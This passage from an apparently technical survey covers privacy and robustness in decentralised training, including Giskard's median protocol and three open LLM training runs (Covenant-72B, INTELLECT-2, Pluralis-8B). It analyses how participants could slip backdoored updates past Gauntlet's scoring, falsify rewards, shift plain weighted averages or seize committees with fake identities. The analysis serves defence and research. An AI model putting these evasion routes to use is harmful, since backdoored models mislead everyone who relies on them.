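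They prove that if few participants are malicious, accuracy is close to that of training with a trusted server, even if the malicious ones reveal their seeds to the server. Their experiments use small images of digits and clothing. However, the filter needs one machine to receive all the noisy updates. *Giskard* is one of the few attempts to combine privacy and robustness without such a machine. *ImprovDML* (2025), which addresses the same problem, notes that few such attempts exist.

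### Finding a median from hidden answers

Giskard (Touat et al.) uses multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate with pieces of data that reveal nothing individually. In principle, this method can run any robust rule on hidden updates, but comparing and sorting hidden numbers is very slow. Giskard therefore finds the median of each parameter through yes-or-no questions that peers answer from their own values.

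Suppose six honest peers hold 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, a seventh is malicious, and all values should lie between 0 and 16. To find the median, the network first asks who holds a value of at most 8. At least six of the seven say yes, so the median is at most 8, and the network next asks about 4. When it asks about 2, three honest peers say yes and three say no, so the attacker's answer decides the majority. However the attacker answers, the result stays between 2 and 3.

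Each peer splits its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, among a small random committee. The committee checks that the hidden answer b is either 0 or 1 by testing whether b · (1 − b) = 0. Other committees add up the counts, and the last one adds noise before revealing the total. Nobody sees an individual answer. Because the noise is added after the counting, it does not make honest updates look more scattered.

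In a test with 11,850 peers learning handwritten characters, 24% of them malicious, this approach was more accurate than local noise in 11 of 12 settings. Under the attack where the difference was largest, it reached 63% accuracy with ε = 100, compared with 16% for local noise combined with CafCor's filter. But ε = 100 guarantees almost no privacy, and the researchers simulated the learning without the encryption.

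The protocol scales well with the number of peers but not with the size of the model. With 10% malicious peers, the calculated traffic for the busiest peer rises from 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 peers to 2 terabytes in a network of a million. These figures are for the median of a single parameter, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The noise also grows with the number of questions. For a million parameters, ten questions for each and 100 rounds, the paper's formula gives a typical error of about 18,000 on every count at ε = 10, which is more than the number of peers in the test.

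The median also handles uneven data poorly. In a test without privacy noise, 25 of 100 peers were malicious and most honest peers had examples of only a few digits. Under one attack, the model reached 18% accuracy with Giskard's median and 97% with CafCor's filter. Touat and colleagues consider that filter to require too much computation to run on hidden updates, so the rule that best tolerates differences between honest peers is not available here.

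The table compares what the methods that combine privacy with robustness guarantee, with DECOR for reference.

| Method | Malicious share it can tolerate | What the proofs cover | What an honest peer must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECOR | None | Privacy on any connected graph, and accuracy mainly for problems with a single best solution | Limited pooling of seeds |
| Independent noise with SMEA | Under half | Privacy, and the best possible error for problems with a single best solution | A server that follows the protocol |
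| CafCor | Under half, with the best accuracy when few are malicious | Privacy and accuracy | A server that follows the protocol, and honest participants who keep their seeds secret |
| Giskard | Under a quarter | Privacy, and a median close to the honest average | Verified keys, messages that arrive on time, and attackers who cannot choose whom to corrupt during training |

An attacker with enough fake identities could take enough seats on one of Giskard's committees to read the answers that peers thought were hidden.

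### Robust rules that make models more revealing

Robustness can reduce privacy even when nobody hides anything. Rules such as ClippedGossip make a peer rely more on its own model, which then leaks more about its data (see "What peers can learn about each other's data"). Suppose a peer gives equal weight to its own model and those of four neighbours. If every neighbour is four times as far away as ClippedGossip's limit allows, the rule shortens each difference to a quarter. The peer's own model then makes up

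1 − 4 · (1/5) · (1/4) = 0.8

of the result, instead of 0.2. BALANCE, with the settings its designers used, always gives a peer's own model at least half the weight.

Pasquini and colleagues tested ClippedGossip against the echo attack in their torus of 36 peers. They explain that clipping has much the same effect as the attack, since both increase the influence of the victim's own data. With a clipping limit close to zero, each peer trains practically alone, and the echo attack gains the attacker little more.

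Their test covered one rule on one graph, so it doesn't show that every robust rule leaks more. A median over the whole network, as in Giskard, gives no extra weight to a peer's own update. The problem is most serious for rules that treat a peer's own model as the only one it can trust, but this property also makes those rules attractive to peers who don't know each other. Peers could add noise to hide the traces, but the noise would push honest models farther apart, and a fixed clipping limit would then cut off even more of what neighbours contribute.

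## What training runs open to strangers rely on

Groups that train on public data can leave every update open to inspection. Three recent language models came from runs of this kind, in which strangers supplied much of the computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI trained using Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, and strangers took part only in its reinforcement learning. Pluralis Research trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B, the subject of *Agora*, between 14 May and 23 June 2026.

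| | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone, but a peer needs at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs | Anyone whose machine passes compatibility checks and gets an invitation | Anyone whose machine meets the requirements, up to 60 at a time |
| What strangers send | Compressed updates to the whole model | Answers to mathematics and programming problems | Activations, their gradients, and the parameters of one middle stage |
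| Who checks it, and how | A validator measures whether updates reduce the model's error | Trusted validators check how the peer generated the answers | An admission server checks the machine and its software, and the operator monitors the run |
| What a cheat can lose | Payments and influence on the model | A financial penalty and its place in the run | Its place in the run |
| What remains central | The leading validator, the scoring rules and cloud storage | The training cluster, validators, relay servers and task scheduler | The admission server, the first and last stages, and the machines that do the averaging |

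### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B used data parallelism. In each round, every peer trained its copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, then uploaded the change in its parameters to its own cloud storage at Cloudflare. A validator chose up to 20 of these updates, and all peers downloaded and averaged them.

The scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe in detail. A round worked as follows:

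1. Each peer received its own portion of the training data. It had to train on this portion, though it could add other data, and upload its update within a short window at the end of the round.
2. The validator ran quick checks on many peers. It tested whether the update had arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the peer's parameters matched its own copy of the model. Each failure multiplied part of the peer's score, μ, by 0.75, so five failures in a row left 24% of it.
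3. The validator picked five peers at random. It applied each one's update separately, in a small step, and measured how much the model's error fell on a random sample of data. If the error fell from 2.50 to 2.48, the peer's loss score was 0.02.
4. Loss scores fluctuate a lot between rounds, so the validator used them only to rank the five peers against each other. It then adjusted each peer's long-term rating, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
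5. The validator also measured the improvement on the peer's assigned data. It recorded +1 if this was larger than the improvement on random data and −1 if it was smaller, and μ is the running average of these results.
6. The peer's score was its rating multiplied by μ. The 15 peers with the highest scores contributed equally to the model, and the others contributed nothing.

Step 5 is meant to catch copying. All uploads are public, so a peer can wait for someone else's update and submit it as its own, or register several times and upload the same update under each name. A copied update was not trained on the copier's assigned data, so it should do better on that data only about half the time, which brings μ and the score close to zero.

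The validator calculates payments by subtracting the lowest score from all the others and squaring the results. This is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. If a score grows in proportion to computing power, one peer with ten GPUs earns 10² = 100 units, while ten peers with one GPU each earn 10 · 1² = 10 in total. But if doubling the hardware less than doubles the score, the single peer's advantage shrinks. If scores grow as the square root of computing power, both arrangements earn 10.

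Squaring affects only the payments, so an attacker can still gain influence over the model by splitting hardware across several peers, because every selected peer has the same weight regardless of its hardware. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributing peers per round, so an attacker controlling nine of them would outweigh the honest peers combined. At eight GPUs per peer, the attacker would need 72 GPUs and updates that rank among the best.

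### What a peer gains by optimising the score

Gauntlet rewards updates that reduce the error immediately, but these do not always lead to the best model. Lowering the learning rate, for example, often reduces the error quickly but slows later progress. Peers in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could modify the training program they received. During the first half of the run, the error fell faster than in the researchers' comparison run, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers had processed more data or tuned their settings for an immediate improvement.

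The early lead did not produce a clearly better model. On three standard tests, the finished model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2, while the comparison model scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. These results are consistent with peers improving their own scores at the expense of later progress, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how much data the peers processed.

The check for copying also leaves some room for cheating, because it records only whether an update does better on the assigned data, not how much of the update the peer computed itself.

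The validator tests updates only on ordinary training text, and the published scoring rules include no check for backdoor triggers. A saboteur could therefore submit an update that combines honest training with a backdoor. This update would reduce the error on ordinary text about as much as an honest one, and the saboteur would be paid for it.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that a peer could send a destructive update before its score drops. The validator compared five peers per round, while 15 contributed, so on average it tested a given contributor's update in at most a third of the rounds. To limit the damage, the researchers scaled all updates to the same length before averaging. They then used only the sign of each averaged value, so that every parameter moved by the same small amount. Covenant-72B also scales updates, but relative to their median length,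 and its published update rule does not include the sign step.

### Who controls the scores

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), a subnet has at most 256 participants. Those who do the work receive 41% of the payments, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%. The network's currency was worth about $345 per unit in March 2026, so a high score is worth money.

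A peer that cheats can therefore lose future income. In Gauntlet, the validators, rather than the peers, must put up a deposit. Like the deposits described in "Checking that a stranger did the assigned work", lost income may deter a lazy peer but not a saboteur, who can treat the payments as a bonus.

The validators hold much of the power that a server has in federated training. In principle, several validators score the peers and Bittensor combines their results, but in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of selected peers and the copy of the model that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise it. Until then, anyone who controls that validator can decide whose updates enter the model.

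The subnet's creator defines both the task and the way validators score it, and these rules are kept outside the blockchain (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). The blockchain can record who received which score, but it does not guarantee that the scoring method measures anything useful.

### INTELLECT-2: strangers write answers and trusted machines train

Prime Intellect gave strangers a much narrower role. They generated answers to mathematics and programming problems but sent no updates to the model, which a trusted cluster trained. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so strangers still did roughly 80% of the computation.

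Trusted validators checked a random selection of the answer files. Besides TOPLOC, the fingerprint that shows which model processed a text, *INTELLECT-2* lists several tests aimed at peers that want to save effort:

- A peer might cut its answers short. Each answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or end with the model's own end marker, and the model had to give that marker a probability above 10%.
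- A peer might fingerprint an answer that a smaller model wrote. The correct model would then consider many of the tokens very unlikely, and the validators looked for this pattern.
- A peer might choose easy problems. A formula based on its network address and the training step therefore determined which problems it had to answer.

If a file failed, the peer that sent it lost its place and was penalised. The report does not give the size of the penalty.

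These checks leave two gaps. First, for programming problems, the peer's own machine ran the tests that decided whether an answer was correct. The validators checked that reported rewards were within the permitted range, but none of the listed checks repeats the scoring, so a peer could apparently report a wrong answer as correct. Second, the checks do not require a peer to generate its answer from prescribed random numbers, so it could generate many answers and submit the one that suits its purpose. In the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, attackers selected the longest correct answers in this way. That attack would have been harder here, because INTELLECT-2's rewards included a penalty for missing a target length.

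Prime Intellect distributed new versions of the model through trusted relay servers. It decided against letting peers pass them to each other because peers would have seen each other's IP addresses and could have used them for attacks. Each peer compared a hash of its download with one from the training cluster. A central scheduler assigned tasks, and a central directory kept the list of machines. The team planned to replace both with a peer-to-peer system.

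### Pluralis-8B: an open middle section

Pluralis split its model into seven pipeline stages. It ran the first and last stages itself and let strangers join only the five in between. Strangers needed a fast internet connection and a consumer graphics card, or a comparable data-centre card, with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 of 60,000 training steps.

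This arrangement matches two assumptions behind SENTINEL, which Pluralis researchers also developed. SENTINEL assumes that honest peers hold the first and last stages and that training starts without strangers. Its verifiers would also have fitted naturally on the run's trainers, the machines that passed all activations from one stage to the next. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe verifiers as a simple addition to such machines.

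An admission server, the Authorizer, controlled access. It measured each machine's capabilities, assigned it to a stage and issued a signed pass that other machines could verify without contacting the server. The passes expired quickly, so Pluralis could exclude a peer by not renewing its pass. The Authorizer also checked that a newcomer was running an unmodified version of the official program, which *Agora* presents as protection against corrupted gradients and poisoned parameters. However, an attacker who owns the machine may be able to show the server the official program and then run a different one.

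The security of the averaging seems to depend heavily on this check. Every 20 steps, the machines at each stage averaged 5% of their parameters. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, so an unreliable stranger could not interrupt the process. But the calculation was a plain weighted mean, which a single sender can shift by any amount. Each machine was weighted by the number of examples it had processed, which it counted itself. A modified program could therefore send false parameters and exaggerate their weight. Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend a robust rule for this exchange.

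Pluralis's own machines would make such a rule easier to apply. A full middle stage had four of them and about twelve from strangers, so attackers would need eight of the twelve strangers' places to control half the stage. If a quarter of all strangers were malicious and the server placed them at random, the chance of this would be 0.3% in a given stage, or about 1.4% in at least one of the five. In a stage with eight strangers and no trusted machines, the chance of attackers controlling half would be 11%. These figures apply to a single moment, and the risk over 40 days is higher because the participants kept changing.

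Pluralis supplied a large part of the hardware for this protection. The first and last stages alone accounted for about 30% of the run's computing power. In total, Pluralis operated 44 of the roughly 100 machines that held parts of the model.

### Disturbances during the runs

The most detailed record comes from Pluralis-8B. Strangers' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, many left at once and the model's error rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. Training also slowed down twice, once because a middle stage had lost much of its computing power and once because too few trainers were running. A fault in the admission process occasionally let in a few more machines than the limit of 60.

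The Authorizer rejected 99.98% of 3.3 million requests to join. About 89% of the rejected requests came while the run was full, often as repeat requests from the same few dozen machines, and another 10.5% were malformed. Fewer than 0.5% were rejected for other reasons. *Agora* includes modified programs in this last group, along with outdated programs, blocked connections and invalid access codes. These figures cannot show whether anyone tried to sabotage the run.

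In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and an average of 16.9 had theirs used. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that seemed poor or dishonest, such as suspected copies, but they do not say how many there were of each kind. The organisers also changed the training plan during the run, keeping the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps because fewer peers had taken part than expected, and later reducing the size of the shared update when progress stalled.

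Scaling all updates to the same length reportedly made Byzantine peers much less harmful in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, but the 2025 paper gives no figures on how many there were or what they did. *INTELLECT-2* describes how validators reject files, but not how often they did.

The finished models are the best evidence that nobody seriously disrupted training, although their performance would not reveal a backdoor. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. Pluralis-8B's error stayed close to that of a reference run on reliable machines, though the comparison covers only the first 27,000 steps.

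A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety for other reasons too. The companies that ran the training wrote the reports, and they have an interest in showing that it worked. Sabotage can also look like an ordinary fault. Before INTELLECT-2's main run, for instance, test runs collapsed, and the team believes a single faulty routine in its software was the cause. Attackers may also have had little reason to target these models, but that could change if many people came to depend on one.

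Three runs are too few to show that attacks are rare. Even if saboteurs attacked 63% of all such runs, there would still be a 5% chance that three runs all escaped attack (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### Whether these runs do without a server

None of the three meets the definition of training without a server. INTELLECT-2 is the clearest case, because one trusted cluster computed every change to the model. *Agora* states that the Pluralis run "was not decentralized", although the company hopes to remove the central parts eventually. Covenant-72B comes closest, since each peer held the whole model and did the averaging itself. But the peers relied on a validator to select the updates and sent all their messages through one cloud provider.

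The central parts prevent several of the attacks described in earlier sections. In Covenant-72B, a peer could not choose a favourable position in the network, and it could not easily send different updates to different neighbours because everyone downloaded the same file from that peer's storage space. But the central parts also gave power to those who ran them. A dishonest validator could favour its own peers, and a dishonest Pluralis could have replaced the averages with parameters of its choice.

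Removing the validator would be difficult with this kind of scoring. In an early version of Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' models drift apart, as they do in gossip training. They then could not easily tell whether a bad score meant a poor update or just a difference between the peer's model and the validator's. They concluded that the validator needs one shared model as a reference. Gossip training has no such model, so it would need a different way to measure what each peer contributes.

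### How the runs compare with published experiments

The live runs used much larger models than most of the experiments on attacks and defences, but not necessarily more participants.

| Experiment or run | Largest model, in billions of parameters | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues: backdoor from a middle stage | 1 | 4 stages |
| Blagoev and colleagues: poisoned answers | 3 | 4 peers |
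| Dolatabadi and colleagues: SENTINEL | 4 | 176 machines |
| Lu and colleagues: false activations | 7 | 6 machines |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | About 60 strangers' machines at a time, 330 in total |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 | 18 contributors thanked by name |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 16.9 contributing peers on average, at least 70 in total |

Covenant-72B's model was 18 times as large as the largest model in the SENTINEL experiments, and INTELLECT-2's was about ten times as large as the largest that Blagoev and colleagues attacked. Most experiments on robust gossip used small image classifiers, but they often had 20 to 100 peers, more than contributed to a typical round of Covenant-72B.

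Blagoev and colleagues found that most of their attacks took longer to work when they doubled the model's size, so larger models are not necessarily easier to attack. The length of a run may matter more. SENTINEL's main experiments lasted 5,000 steps and Pluralis-8B took 60,000, which gives an attacker 12 times as many steps to make small changes.

Participants in paid runs also behave differently from those in most experiments, where researchers decide in advance which peers are malicious and what they will do. In a paid run, even peers without hostile intentions try whatever might raise their income, and they can adjust their behaviour as they see how it affects their scores. The published experiments provide little evidence of how well a defence holds up after months of this.
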